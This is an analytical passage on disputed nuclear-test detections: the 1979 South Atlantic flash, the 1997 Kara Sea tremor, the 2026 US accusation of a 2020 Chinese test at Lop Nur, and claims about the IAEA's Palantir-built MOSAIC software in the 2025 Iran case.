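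The Defense Intelligence Agency put the probability that a single meteoroid caused the signal below one in 100 billion. That would settle the matter only if a meteoroid were the only alternative to a bomb. *M* also includes faults and reflections that nobody has thought of, and the satellites did record signals, known as the zoo, that nobody could explain. None of the 83 zoo signals in the sample, which covered 22.8 years of operation, had a convincing double flash. With 95 percent confidence, that rules out only rates above about one false double flash in eight years.

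The panel's estimate of *q* was also uncertain. According to one member, the panel thought at the start that the odds were 4 to 1 in favor of an explosion, and at the end that they were 4 to 1 against. That shift is justified only if the evidence the panel saw in between was 16 times as likely without an explosion as with one. The mismatch could justify the shift alone only if no more than about one explosion in 16 would produce it. The panel compared the signal with twelve earlier explosions that showed no mismatch, but twelve such recordings are also compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a mismatch in up to 22 percent of explosions. If the rate were that high, the rest of the shift would have to come from the lack of confirmation elsewhere.

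*T* depends on whether a state had the means and a reason to test, which the sensors cannot measure. Press had limited the panel to technical questions, while intelligence analysts also knew that Israel had a nuclear weapons programme and that South Africa had prepared what looked like a test site in 1977. The panel and the analysts could therefore reach different conclusions from the same recording in good faith. However, not all the intelligence reports are independent evidence of an explosion. At the National Security Council's request, an interagency study of December 1979 assumed that one had occurred.

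### Alleged political pressure

The Carter administration had strong reasons to hope that the flash was not a nuclear test. The main suspects were South Africa, with which it was negotiating over nuclear safeguards, and Israel, whose peace treaty with Egypt Carter had helped to conclude six months earlier. Burr and Cohen, who believe that the flash was a test, argue that sanctions against Israel would have been a political catastrophe. Memos from the time detail officials' worries about South Africa, including the effect on talks over Rhodesia and Namibia.

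It is much harder to show that these interests changed the panel's verdict. Krzyzaniak (2019) calls the affair a cover-up in the subtitle of *Double Flash*. The best-known contemporary charge came from Jack Varona, a senior scientist at the Defense Intelligence Agency. He considered the panel's report a whitewash "due to political considerations", according to a State Department memo, *Naval Research Laboratory (NRL) Analysis of Data Relevant to 22 September 1979* (Martin, 1980). Varona was in a good position to criticize the panel's evidence, but the memo gives no instance of anyone putting pressure on the panel's members. Leonard Weiss, a Senate aide, recalled a senior State Department official telling him that his reputation would be destroyed if he kept calling the event a nuclear test, but this is evidence of pressure on a critic rather than on the panel.

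Garwin denied that the White House had pressured the panel, and said that the members he knew well would have resigned rather than slant their findings. Berman, who thought the panel was wrong about underwater sound, still considered Ruina honest. On 27 February 1980, after the panel had tentatively reached a reassuring conclusion, President Carter wrote in his diary of a "growing belief among our scientists" that Israel had tested a weapon at sea.

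The handling of the Navy's report is more troubling. Martin noted that the panel did not have all the Navy's findings when it reported in May. The laboratory sent the White House the full report on 30 June 1980. On 17 July the White House published a declassified version of the panel's report, which still said there was no persuasive evidence to corroborate an explosion. Berman believed the administration had buried his work by classifying it so highly that hardly anyone could read it. But he acknowledged that the report drew on secret sensors, which would have been a good reason to classify it in 1980. That reason was much weaker by 2019, when the report was still secret and Garwin was still asking to see it.

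## The Kara Sea event, 1997

On 16 August 1997, a small tremor occurred under the Kara Sea, off the Russian Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya. Russia was conducting weapons experiments at its nuclear test site on the islands that week, and the CIA told senior officials that Russia had probably carried out a nuclear test. Russia had signed the test-ban treaty less than a year before. Norwegian seismologists worked out within days that the tremor had come from under the sea, but the CIA took eleven weeks to withdraw its claim. Much of the evidence on the 1979 flash is still secret, but the most important recordings of the Kara Sea event were public, so outsiders could trace the mistake almost step by step.

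### From alert to retraction

*U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation* (Smith, 1997), a Washington Post article, reported the government's side of the story. *Small Earthquake Near Russian Test Site Leads to U.S. Charges of Cheating* (Sykes, 1997) reconstructed what seismologists knew at each stage. The table combines the two accounts.

| Date in 1997 | US government | Seismologists |
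|---|---|---|
| 16 August | | The data centre's software locates the tremor in the Kara Sea |
| 18 August | A classified CIA alert says Russia probably tested | |
| 20 August | Officials begin a campaign to get an explanation from Moscow | |
| 21 August | | Frode Ringdal, the head of NORSAR, faxes the Pentagon that the tremor was at least 100 km from the test site |
| 27–28 August | Officials speak publicly of "explosive characteristics" | |
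| 4 September | A classified Air Force study places the tremor 130 km from the site | |
| 23 October | | Two Columbia University seismologists publish the case for an earthquake |
| 4 November | The CIA says the tremor was not nuclear | |

Columbia seismologists Richards and Kim (1997) put the tremor's magnitude at about 3.5 in *Testing the nuclear test-ban treaty*. The data centre had published 3.9, an average of uncorrected readings from two stations. Sykes explains that such averages come out too high because weak events register mainly at unusually sensitive stations. He compared the tremor with a 1986 earthquake in the same area and got 3.25. A nuclear explosion of that magnitude would have yielded about 50 tons. Pentagon officials had told the Washington Times with "high confidence" that the tremor was a test of 100 to 1,000 tons.

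### How an eight-second delay moved the event offshore

The gap between the arrival of the P waves and the slower S waves at a station grows with distance. The gap at one station gives the distance to the source but not the direction, which leaves a circle of possible locations around the station. One of the stations that the United States used to monitor Novaya Zemlya is at Lahti, in southern Finland. *False Accusations, Undetected Tests and Implications for the CTB Treaty* (van der Vink, Park and colleagues, 1998) points out that Lahti is, by coincidence, almost exactly as far from the test site as from the site of the tremor. The gap at Lahti was therefore nearly the same as for the last Soviet nuclear test, in October 1990.

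According to *False and Misleading Claims about Verification during the Senate Debate* (Sykes, 2000), the US government first located the tremor with only two stations, both in southern Scandinavia. The resulting uncertainty region included both the test site and the true location. Sykes believes someone then entered the position of a past nuclear test as that of the tremor. He pieced this account together from press reports and open data, so it is not official.

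Recordings from a third station, Kevo in northern Finland, were enough to rule out the test site. The gap between the P and S waves there was about eight seconds longer for the tremor than for the 1990 explosion. Richards and Kim put the explosion at 1,048 kilometres from Kevo and the tremor at 1,127. Because they compared two recordings from the same instrument, most errors in the assumed speed of the waves cancelled out. A US laboratory study, *The 16 August 1997 Novaya Zemlya seismic event*, also found from the Kevo recordings that the tremor was at least 80 kilometres east of the test site. Using a second station as well, it placed the tremor under the Kara Sea, more than 100 kilometres southeast of the site.

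The prototype of the International Data Centre, then in Arlington, Virginia, had come close to this answer from the start. Its software located the tremor about an hour after it happened, using three stations, and later estimates used four, five and finally six. None included the nearest treaty station, in northern Norway, which was being repaired. By the coordinates in Ringdal, Kvaerna and colleagues' *The seismic event near Novaya Zemlya on 16 August 1997* (1997), the automatic location was about 32 kilometres from their best estimate, and the reviewed location about 17. But they write that the centre's first analysis did not rule out a location on land, so the early data were less clear than some critics later suggested.

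The uncertainty region mattered more than the estimated location. Ringdal and colleagues drew an ellipse that extended about 10 kilometres from its centre along its longer axis, and warned that the real error might be larger. Even an ellipse several times larger would have excluded a test site more than 100 kilometres away. Richards and Kim also found that ellipses based on different assumptions about the Earth's structure all lay entirely at sea.

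The offshore location also nearly settled what the event was. The water there is about 400 metres deep, and a secret nuclear test beneath it would have required a vast drilling operation. Richards and Kim argued that the tremor had to be an earthquake because there were no signs of drilling, underwater sound or radioactive debris.

The analysts had fixed the event's depth at zero, as they often did for small, shallow events with no station close by. The Washington Times reported this default setting as a measurement from monitoring equipment, and said it did not fit an underwater earthquake. Sykes thought the data would fit any depth down to about 30 kilometres.

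### The second tremor and the past explosions

A second, weaker tremor followed about four hours later. The data centre had not listed it because it did not meet the centre's criteria for an event. Ringdal and colleagues found it by looking through recordings from Spitsbergen and gave it a magnitude of 2.6. Recordings from Amderma, a Russian station south of the islands, later showed nearly the same wave shapes for both tremors, with the second about a tenth the size.

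Earthquakes commonly have aftershocks, but any that followed a small nuclear explosion at Novaya Zemlya would be too weak to detect. The second tremor was therefore evidence for an earthquake, though Ringdal and colleagues would have preferred several aftershocks and found no more in the following two weeks. According to Sykes, some people in the United States suggested instead that Russia had buried two bombs in the sea floor and set them off four hours apart. That would fit the timing, but it would mean that two secret seabed operations had gone unnoticed instead of one.

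Richards and Kim also compared the Kevo recording with those of earlier Soviet explosions. The tremor's P waves were weaker relative to its S waves than the explosions' were, as is typical of earthquakes. Richards and Kim had no Kevo recording of a known earthquake, so this comparison mainly showed that the tremor did not resemble the explosions. The US laboratory study partly filled this gap, finding that at frequencies above 4 hertz the tremor matched the region's earthquakes and clearly differed from nuclear explosions.

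Ringdal and colleagues were more cautious, calling the same ratio inconclusive. They could not find the surface waves needed for the usual comparison of two magnitudes. They thought the offshore location suggested an earthquake, but said the data did not allow a firm conclusion. The evidence against a test at the Russian site was thus much stronger than the waveform evidence for an earthquake.

The CIA's *Review of Activity and Events Related to Russian Nuclear Test Site* (1997) reported that four outside experts had concluded the tremor was "almost certainly not associated" with the test site and was not nuclear, but that experts could not say for certain whether it was an earthquake or an explosion. In Arms Control Association's *Testing the CTB Regime*, Spurgeon Keeny called this an evasion. The Norwegians wrote something similar the same month, although Sykes later added that a chemical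 explosion in the sea would have left a peak in the recording's frequencies, and there was none.

### Why the satellites seemed to confirm the seismometers

Satellite pictures from 14 and 16 August had already made US analysts suspicious. Press reports described the activity at the test site as "a dead ringer" for nuclear test preparations. Technicians were lowering equipment, plugging holes and laying cables. Russia said it was conducting subcritical experiments, which are legal, and the CIA's panel later agreed that weapons-related experiments had taken place. From above, preparations for a subcritical experiment look nearly identical to those for a nuclear test.

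Neither signal was strong evidence alone, but each made the other look worse. The activity made the test site seem the likeliest source of a poorly located tremor, and the tremor made the activity look like a test. A rough calculation shows how persuasive this could be. Suppose that an analyst who saw the activity gave a 1 in 100 chance, an invented figure, that it meant a nuclear test large enough to detect. Sykes counted five small earthquakes on or near Novaya Zemlya in 11 years, so the chance of one in any three-day period was about 0.37 percent. If a tremor then came from what could be the test site, the probability of a test would be

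0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0037) ≈ 0.73

or 73 percent. With a starting chance of 1 in 1,000, it would be 21 percent. The alarm of 18 August was therefore not absurd for someone who had only two stations. But the result depends on the tremor possibly having come from the test site. The delay at Kevo ruled that out, so the tremor was no longer evidence about the site at all, and the analyst should have gone back to 1 in 100.

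Such coincidences were also less unusual than they seemed. In January 1996, a magnitude 2.4 tremor had coincided with reports of suspicious activity at Novaya Zemlya. The Washington Times reported a suspected test, but the tremor was more than 200 kilometres from the site and proved to be another earthquake.

The same reasoning could have incriminated the United States. Keeny noted in *Aftershocks From the Novaya Zemlya Earthquake* that the United States was preparing a subcritical experiment in Nevada in September 1997 when an earthquake occurred nearby. Van der Vink and colleagues reported that instruments recorded four earthquakes at the Nevada site on the day of the experiment.

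### A fast alarm and a slow correction

Robert Bell of the National Security Council defended the government's speed at an October press conference that appears in the Arms Control Association's *The Issues Behind the CTB Treaty Ratification Debate*. He said that data about the tremor were already on the internet and a leak was likely within hours, so officials had to approach Moscow at once. He also denied that the United States had ever accused Russia of testing. The public statements support this denial, since officials said in them that they had reached no conclusion. But the CIA had written "probably" in its alert, and Smith reports that the State Department summoned the Russian ambassador to hear a strong complaint.

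Bell had a fair point about leaks, and a government cannot wait for a published paper before asking another government what happened. The more serious failure was that officials did not update their account. The National Security Council had prepared a statement in case of a leak, describing a seismic event "with explosive characteristics" near the test site. Officials released it on 27 August, six days after Ringdal's fax reached the Pentagon. On 28 August the Washington Times quoted Ralph Alewine, who had received the fax and directed the Pentagon's nuclear treaty programs, using almost exactly the words of the prepared statement. A Pentagon spokesman used them again at a briefing (Cerniello, in *U.S. Investigating Seismic Event Near Russian Nuclear Test Site*). Readers could easily have thought that several officials had reached the same judgement, when they were repeating one text.

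Sykes concluded that the leak was meant to discredit the treaty. He had argued with the same Pentagon officials over Soviet yields, so he was not a neutral observer. His evidence is mostly that the leak came a few weeks before President Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate. Officials who were merely reluctant to withdraw a warning would have behaved in much the same way.

A short delay before the CIA's alert would have helped a great deal. Van der Vink and colleagues argue that analysts using all the available stations would have known within hours that the tremor was offshore. That may be too optimistic, because Ringdal and colleagues say they needed some time to collect data from stations outside the treaty network. Even so, their fax arrived only three days after the alert.

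Outsiders could correct the government because the data centre's bulletin was on the web and Kevo belonged to an open research network that the US Geological Survey ran with American universities. But the Air Force center that received the treaty data released recordings from only three American stations, and Richard Garwin complained that American seismologists had to get data from Norway when the same data were already in Arlington. The Pentagon also withdrew permission for the data centre's director to present its analysis at a research meeting on 25 September, a decision Richards and Kim blamed on bureaucratic concerns.

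Bell argued that the treaty, once in force, would help resolve such cases through on-site inspections, but an inspection would not have helped much here. Keeny pointed out that inspectors would have been limited to 1,000 square kilometres around the tremor, all of it under the Arctic Ocean. They would have had no right to visit the test site, where the activity that had raised suspicion took place.

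### The Senate debate

Both sides in the American debate used the event immediately. Cerniello reports that Senator Jon Kyl, a Republican opponent of the treaty, asked in the Washington Times on 29 August 1997 when the administration would "get serious about Russian violations". Supporters replied that six of the treaty's stations had detected the tremor even though the network was unfinished. Both arguments continued after the accusation ended, because opponents could cite the months of official uncertainty as proof that the treaty was unverifiable.

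The treaty was then pending in the Senate for two years. On 30 September 1999, the majority leader, Trent Lott, asked for a vote within two weeks (Congressional Research Service (2001)). Three days later the Washington Post reported that the CIA could not monitor small Russian tests precisely enough to ensure compliance, and cited two suspicious events at Novaya Zemlya that September. Opponents called this proof that the treaty was unverifiable, while the administration said the treaty would provide new tools for detecting tests (Bellona). Norwegian monitoring, which could have detected a tremor as small as magnitude 1.84, had found none from the site on 23 September, the date of one of the events. Sykes calculated that any explosion that day must have yielded less than about one ton, unless Russia had muffled it.

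Seismologists tried to answer the doubts. On 6 October two of their professional societies said that worldwide monitoring would meet the treaty's verification goals. The speakers at the press conference included van der Vink, Park and Terry Wallace, who had all worked on the 1998 article about the false alarm (American Geophysical Union (1999)). Sidney Drell, a physicist who had served on the CIA panel that declined to call the tremor an earthquake, still told senators that the treaty could be "effectively verified".

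The treaty needed a two-thirds majority in the Senate, but on 13 October 1999 senators rejected it by 51 votes to 48. The 1997 event probably had little direct effect on the result. Kimball (2009), in *Learning from the 1999 Vote on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, attributes the defeat more to partisan division and the supporters' political miscalculations than to the substance of the treaty. Sykes thinks the event mattered indirectly, because the people who had mishandled it kept their jobs and later misinformed senators. He gives no direct evidence for this, and it would be hard to find because the only witness who testified specifically about verification, the CIA's deputy director, spoke in a closed session.

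## The accusation that China tested in June 2020

On 22 June 2020, a seismic station in Kazakhstan recorded a tremor so weak that it drew no public attention. In February 2026, the US government called it a secret Chinese nuclear test. Independent seismologists have found the tremor at only one station. When Russia came under similar suspicion in 1997, recordings from an additional station cleared it.

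### The American claim

Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, made the accusation at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva on 6 February 2026, the day after New START expired, but presented no data. In *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, DiNanno (2026) said that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020, and had prepared for others with yields in the hundreds of tons. He said that the Chinese military had hidden its tests by decoupling, which means setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity to weaken its seismic signal.

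The United States had never before directly accused China of violating its obligations under the test-ban treaty, as Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. In 2019 the State Department had said only that China probably carried out several weapon-related "tests or experiments" in 2018.

DiNanno's colleague Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave details at a Washington think tank on 17 February. According to the transcript, Hudson Institute's *Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw on the End of the New* (2026), he said that station PS23, at Makanchi in Kazakhstan, recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at 09:18 Universal Time. He saw "very little possibility" that the signal was anything but a single explosion, unlike the rapid series of charges that miners fire. Six days later in Geneva he called it "a probable explosion", based on comparisons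 with past explosions and earthquakes, according to the Associated Press' *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026). He had also used the word "probable" at the think tank, which is a much weaker claim than "very little possibility" of anything else.

Yeaw said that nobody could work out the yield from the magnitude if China had used decoupling, but that the seismic graphs made it "pretty obvious" that the test was supercritical. A nuclear explosion strong enough to register in Kazakhstan would have been supercritical, but a seismogram cannot show that an explosion was nuclear. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), from the Polish institute PISM, lists a large conventional blast and a legal subcritical experiment among the events that US analysts could have misread. Radioactive particles or gases would settle this point, but *Allegations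 of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (Osugi, 2026) notes that nobody has announced finding any.

### Detected, listed and identified

The test-ban organization responded to DiNanno the day he spoke, saying that its network had not detected "any event consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion" and that more detailed analysis had not changed that result (CTBTO, 2026). On 17 February, the day of Yeaw's talk, it disclosed that the network had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart, at 09:18. Both were far below the 500-tonne level at which the network can identify a test, so the organization could not say with confidence what had caused them.

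Osugi finds it unclear why the organization did not mention the two events the first time. The reason may be that a tremor recorded at only one station does not qualify for the reviewed bulletin. Kitov found only one entry for the wider region in the days around 22 June, a magnitude 3.87 event 80 minutes after the two events. Someone who checked the bulletin on 6 February would have found nothing at 09:18 and would have had to check the station's own recordings.

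The organization's wording also changed. On 6 February it gave 500 tonnes as the yield from which its network could detect a test, and on 17 February as the yield from which it could identify one. The second version is the accurate one. The Semipalatinsk formula shows how far apart detection and identification can be. By that formula, an explosion of 500 tonnes, or 0.5 kilotons, has a magnitude of

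m = 4.45 + 0.75 log 0.5 ≈ 4.22

while a magnitude of 2.75 corresponds to about 5 tonnes. The formula comes from another site and from mostly larger explosions, so these figures are rough. Still, the second falls within the range of 3 to 15 tonnes that, according to Osugi, NORSAR calculated for the event. A signal of magnitude 2.75 is only about a thirtieth as strong as one of 4.22.

| Level | Approximate magnitude near Lop Nur |
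|---|---|
| One good station can detect an event | 2.75 or lower |
| The reviewed bulletin lists nearly every event | 4.0 |
| The organization can identify a nuclear test | 4.2 |

The middle figure is Kitov's estimate for a large area around Lop Nur, China's test site in the western region of Xinjiang. A station may record a tremor between the first two levels without anyone at the data centre looking at the recording.

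China based its denial on the organization's first answer. On 11 February its ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, said the answer "fully demonstrates" that the accusation is groundless, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China’s Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna* (2026). But the network could not have identified a test this small, so its failure to identify one does not show whether China tested.

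The organization had invited the misunderstanding by declaring in October 2025 that its network "can and will detect" any nuclear test explosion anywhere on the planet (CTBTO, 2025). Yeaw described its retreat from that claim as a belated admission, with some justification. By 29 April 2026, Robert Floyd, the organization's head, was telling reporters in New York that he and his staff were "way less confident" about detecting tests below 500 tonnes, according to the Kurdish broadcaster Rudaw.

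China continued to deny the accusation after the two events became public. Its ambassador in Geneva, Shen Jian, called it a pretext for American testing. Yeaw told the same conference that China had refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as those the United States allows near its own site in Nevada. Recordings from such stations could probably have shown where the tremor came from. The refusal is weak evidence that China tested, but it makes China's denial harder to prove.

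### What one station can show

PS23 is an array, a group of seismometers spread over a few kilometres. A wave reaches them in an order that depends on where it came from, so the array can estimate direction as well as distance. Together these give an imprecise position. Lop Nur is about 720 kilometres (450 miles) from the station, according to *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026). At that range, an error of 5 degrees in the direction moves the estimated position by 63 kilometres, and an error of one second in the gap between the P and S waves moves it by about 10 kilometres.

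The test-ban organization's published coordinates for the two events are about 59 kilometres apart. Osugi puts both events well over 100 kilometres from the test site, whereas Yeaw had placed the event "right near" it. NORSAR also found a small signal from the region at 09:18 but warned, in a passage Liang quotes, that its position "cannot be tightly constrained".

An extract from *Can it Be An Earthquake?*, in the journal Science in Law in Action, explains that two closely spaced jolts can come from an underground explosion and the later collapse of its cavity, or simply from earthquakes. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), a paper from the German foreign policy institute SWP, states as fact that the station's double signal was an explosion and a collapse. But a cavity collapses where the explosion took place, and the published positions of the two events are 59 kilometres apart. If those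 positions are accurate, SWP's explanation fails. They are probably inaccurate, because two unrelated tremors so far apart would rarely come within 12 seconds of each other. In that case the errors run to tens of kilometres, and SWP has no good basis for placing the source beneath the test site.

SWP's argument about size has a similar weakness. It scales up an American estimate of 10 tons on the assumption that China used decoupling, then treats the larger figure as a strong sign that the explosion was nuclear. But the larger figure follows only if there was an explosion that China wanted to hide, which is the point in dispute.

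The seismic waves give the accusation some support. NORSAR found strong P waves compared with S waves, as an explosion would produce, but added that earthquakes can look similar, particularly when only one good station recorded them. An earthquake sends out strong S waves in some directions and weak ones in others, so a station in a weak direction records something like an explosion. Seismologists normally deal with this by comparing stations on several sides. NORSAR concluded that it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. Ben Dando, its head of seismology and verification, told Brumfiel that he did not see "really strong conclusive evidence", and that a natural event was still possible.

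Data from a single station can sometimes provide strong evidence. *Discrimination of the DPRK underground explosions and their aftershocks* (2017) compared North Korea's tests with six aftershocks that followed them, using the ratio of P waves to a type of S wave. At a single South Korean array, each aftershock had a probability above 99.996 percent of not belonging to the same group as the explosions. But that array had recorded several confirmed explosions and their aftershocks from the same small area, and the paper cautions that its results do not apply to ordinary earthquakes there. The station used to assess the 2020 event at Lop Nur had no confirmed test of similar size for comparison.

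Larger events at Lop Nur are also easier to identify. In February 2022, a magnitude 4.8 event occurred near the test site. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) compared recordings from stations across central Asia and found that the event resembled earlier earthquakes in the region more than past nuclear tests.

### Satellite pictures, templates and no learned model

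In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared commercial satellite images of the site's northern tunnels from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. They rightly called the result inconclusive, because China could have used another part of the site, and an explosion deep in a tunnel may leave no sign visible in satellite images. They also found no seismic event at Lop Nur in several public databases, but those databases would rarely include a tremor of magnitude 2.75. They did find an event of magnitude 4.1 about 200 kilometres away, evidently the same one that Kitov found in the reviewed bulletin.

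Kitov searched the network's recordings for 21 to 23 June by matching them against templates from 76 past events. He searched all three days because he had only a date from news reports. His program found 30 possible events in an area of about 7 by 9 degrees around Lop Nur, 12 of them on 22 June. Twenty of the 30 fell between 06:00 and 15:00, which he takes as a sign that most came from mining and other industry. No analyst has reviewed them, and he does not single out any as a possible test or discuss the signal at 09:18.

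| Who | Evidence | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government | Recording at Makanchi | Comparison with past explosions and earthquakes; details unpublished | Probable explosion |
| CTBTO | Its network's recordings | Not described | Two very small events, cause unknown |
| NORSAR | Recording at Makanchi | Strength of P waves against S waves | Can neither confirm nor refute |
| Kitov | Network recordings, three days | Template matching | 30 unreviewed events |
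| Rodgers and Bermudez | Two satellite pictures | Comparison by eye | No significant change |

None of these published analyses used a learned model to decide what the event was. Lori Dengler, a retired geology professor, comes closest to claiming that one played a part. In *A Nuclear Test in China, Maybe*, Dengler (2026) writes that machine learning has made it much easier to tell explosions from earthquakes, and guesses that this is one reason the event resurfaced after nearly six years. Neither DiNanno nor Yeaw mentioned machine learning. NET-VISA was already in use in June 2020, but it does not identify events.

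### What a classifier's score would have added

If the United States had published a classifier's result, say a 95 percent probability of an explosion, other governments could not have used it without knowing how often earthquakes get such a score and how often nuclear tests do.

Researchers could measure how often the classifier mistakes an earthquake for an explosion. Small earthquakes are common in the region, so they could run the classifier on hundreds of them as recorded at Makanchi and count how many it labeled as explosions. China could repeat the exercise. Researchers could not measure how often the classifier would recognize a nuclear test of this size, because there are no confirmed ones at Lop Nur. Dengler gives the magnitudes of the ten tests of 1990 to 1996 as 4.9 to 6.5, so even the weakest produced signals about 140 times as strong as the one from June 2020. A model trained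 on those tests would face a severe distribution shift. Chemical explosions of a few tonnes could fill part of the gap, but a model trained on them would learn to recognize explosions in general, and China could answer that it had set off a conventional charge.

How the analysts arrived at 22 June matters even more than how good the classifier is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 natural tremors of about this size occur near the test site each year, and that one in 20 looks as much like an explosion in the Makanchi recordings as this one did. That gives about one misleading tremor a year. If a spy or an intercepted message had already pointed to 22 June 2020, the chance of a misleading tremor on that day would be about 1 in 365, and the recording would strongly support the accusation. If analysts instead searched ten years of recordings for anything suspicious, they would expect to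 find about ten such tremors even if China had never tested. A better classifier might cut the one in 20 to one in 100, which would help in either case, but outsiders would still not know how the search began.

Yeaw declined to tell Brumfiel whether the US government had intelligence beyond the public seismic readings. When a Japanese reporter asked whether the conclusion rested on circumstantial evidence, he repeated the time and magnitude and urged other countries' seismologists to look at the data. According to UNITED24 Media, the Washington Post reported on 9 March that US intelligence agencies believed China had carried out a series of very small tests in recent years. That makes it more likely that the agencies have other evidence, but agencies that already believe China is testing are also more likely to interpret an ambiguous tremor as a test.

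Any classifier's score would also have come from the same single recording as NORSAR's wave ratio. A government that cited both would seem to have two pieces of evidence, but both might reflect a chance effect of the station's direction from the event.

### The argument over resumed testing

Before the accusation, President Trump said on 30 October 2025 that the United States would test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary, Chris Wright, later said these tests would not include nuclear explosions. According to Osugi, Russia's defence minister proposed preparing for Russian tests. DiNanno brought up China in Geneva while explaining what "equal basis" meant, so China predictably accused Washington of looking for a pretext to test. The United States did have that motive, but this does not make its accusation false.

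Yeaw then said that the president had not yet decided what to do. He argued that a treaty under which rivals could run small tests undetected, while the United States ran none, put his country at an "intolerable disadvantage". By contrast, the test-ban organization says that the treaty has other ways to deal with small explosions, such as inspections, which become available only once the treaty is in force.

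Advocates of testing soon treated it as settled that the event was a nuclear test. *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing* (Schneider, 2026) cites the magnitude of 2.75 as proof that China had gone far beyond the smallest kind of nuclear experiment. The magnitude could show this only if the tremor was a nuclear explosion. *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization* (Salem, 2026) reports that in August Yeaw said suspected Chinese testing justified American preparations to resume explosive tests.

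Proof of a Chinese test would not settle whether the United States should test too, because some who take the accusation seriously still oppose doing so. SWP notes that the United States has carried out 1,054 tests and China 45, so China would learn more from a return to testing. The United States could also not respond quickly, since a simple test would take six to ten months to prepare and a fully instrumented one two to three years. Rodgers and Bermudez also argue that China would gain more. If the administration insists on testing, they suggest an agreement that would permit very small tests, perhaps below 500 tons, under monitoring. The monitoring would have to take place at the test sites, because the international network could not verify that limit from a distance if states muffled their explosions.

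Floyd warned in April that if one state tested, others would follow, and the cycle might never stop. By September the two governments were holding quiet talks about China's growing arsenal, amid American doubts that China was observing the test ban, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026). In such talks the United States could show evidence that it will not publish, and China could offer recordings from its own stations, but outsiders might never learn what either side had shown.

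According to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026), the underground experiment in Nevada on 30 September used only chemical explosives, so it was not a return to nuclear testing.

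## The dispute over the atomic agency's software and Iran, 2025

On 31 May 2025, Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, reported to its Board of Governors that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material at three sites. On 12 June, the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, and Israel attacked Iran the next day. Within a week, commentators claimed that an algorithm from the American software company Palantir had shaped the report. Nobody has published any output from such an algorithm, so the dispute is partly about whether the algorithm exists.

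### MOSAIC and Palantir's part in it

MOSAIC, the Modernization of Safeguards Information Technology, was the agency's project to replace its old computer system, which relied on 20-year-old mainframe technology (Abazi and Coyne, 2018). The new applications keep the accounts of nuclear material, help staff plan and evaluate inspections, manage the cameras and seals, and exchange data securely with governments. According to the IAEA (2018), the completed project cost €41 million, and 150 in-house professionals developed more than 20 applications in three years.

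The agency did not name Palantir in that announcement. Bloomberg had made the company's role public about a week earlier in *Peter Thiel in Eye of Iran Storm as Deadline Looms for Trump* (2018). Citing officials and agency documents, it reported that Palantir had spent years adapting its predictive-policing software for the inspectors, and that the resulting tool was central to MOSAIC's analysis. The tool mapped ties between people, places and nuclear material.

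According to Bloomberg, the tool also helped the agency plan and justify unscheduled visits. The agency had made 60 such visits in Iran since 2016, when the nuclear deal limiting Iran's programme in return for sanctions relief took effect. The tool could process some 400 million "digital objects" from around the world, including social media posts. Palantir declined to comment, and an agency spokesman said that the data-mining programme ran in a secure environment and within the agency's legal framework.

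### Linking records and predicting behaviour

Data integration brings records together so that people can search and compare them. If a laboratory has declared 10 kilograms of uranium and an inspector has measured 9, the software can put the two numbers side by side, and anyone with access can check both records. Prediction estimates something that no record contains, such as the probability that a warehouse holds undeclared uranium. A predictive model needs past examples, and there have been very few secret weapons programmes.

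The agency's own descriptions of MOSAIC are almost entirely about integration. Palantir's maps are harder to classify, because the software selects which ties to draw and an inspector may read a dense cluster of lines as a sign of guilt. But Bloomberg gave no example of the tool rating a site as suspicious or a state as a cheat. By May 2018 the agency had certified Iran's compliance with the deal ten times, so the tool had evidently not led its staff towards an accusation.

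Software that maps connections can mislead analysts even if it makes no predictions. Andreas Persbo, who ran Vertic, a London organisation that advises governments on verification, told Bloomberg that a false assumption entered without a qualifier would produce a false result. "You'll end up convincing yourself that shadows are real," he said. If a forged invoice showed a research institute sending a pump to a warehouse, the software would link the warehouse to the institute, and through it to the institute's scientists, suppliers and other buildings. An analyst might then see a dozen connections to the warehouse that all depend on that one invoice.

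This was a practical worry in 2018. Israel had just announced that its agents had taken 55,000 files and 183 CDs on Iran's past nuclear work from Tehran, and Bloomberg expected the agency to examine them with Palantir's tool. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group warned that even a little false information could set off a flurry of needless snap inspections. The closest Bloomberg came to connecting the software with the evidence in the 2025 report was its prediction that the agency would use the tool on these files.

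### The accusation of June 2025

The claim spread from a post of 19 June 2025 titled "The AI That Triggered a War". The broadcaster Rachel Blevins listed the post among the sources for a programme with Sarah Bils, a co-founder of the website DD Geopolitics. Five days after the post, the Ron Paul Institute reprinted *The key nuclear allegation that started the war* (2025), an article by the commentator Alastair Crooke. It quoted DD Geopolitics at length and claimed that Palantir's algorithm infers "hostile intent" from metadata and patterns of behaviour. In July, ScheerPost (2025) described MOSAIC as a "predictive system" into which the agency had fed all its data from the nuclear deal.

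The claim later reached more established outlets. PassBlue's *Palantir, Seemingly Everywhere All at Once*, an opinion essay by Mona Ali Khalil, a former legal officer at the agency, said that Palantir had "apparently" played a role in the report. In March 2026, Byline Times' *Palantir’s Double Conflict of Interest in the War Against Iran* went much further, claiming that MOSAIC had flagged a surge of enriched uranium just before the Board's vote.

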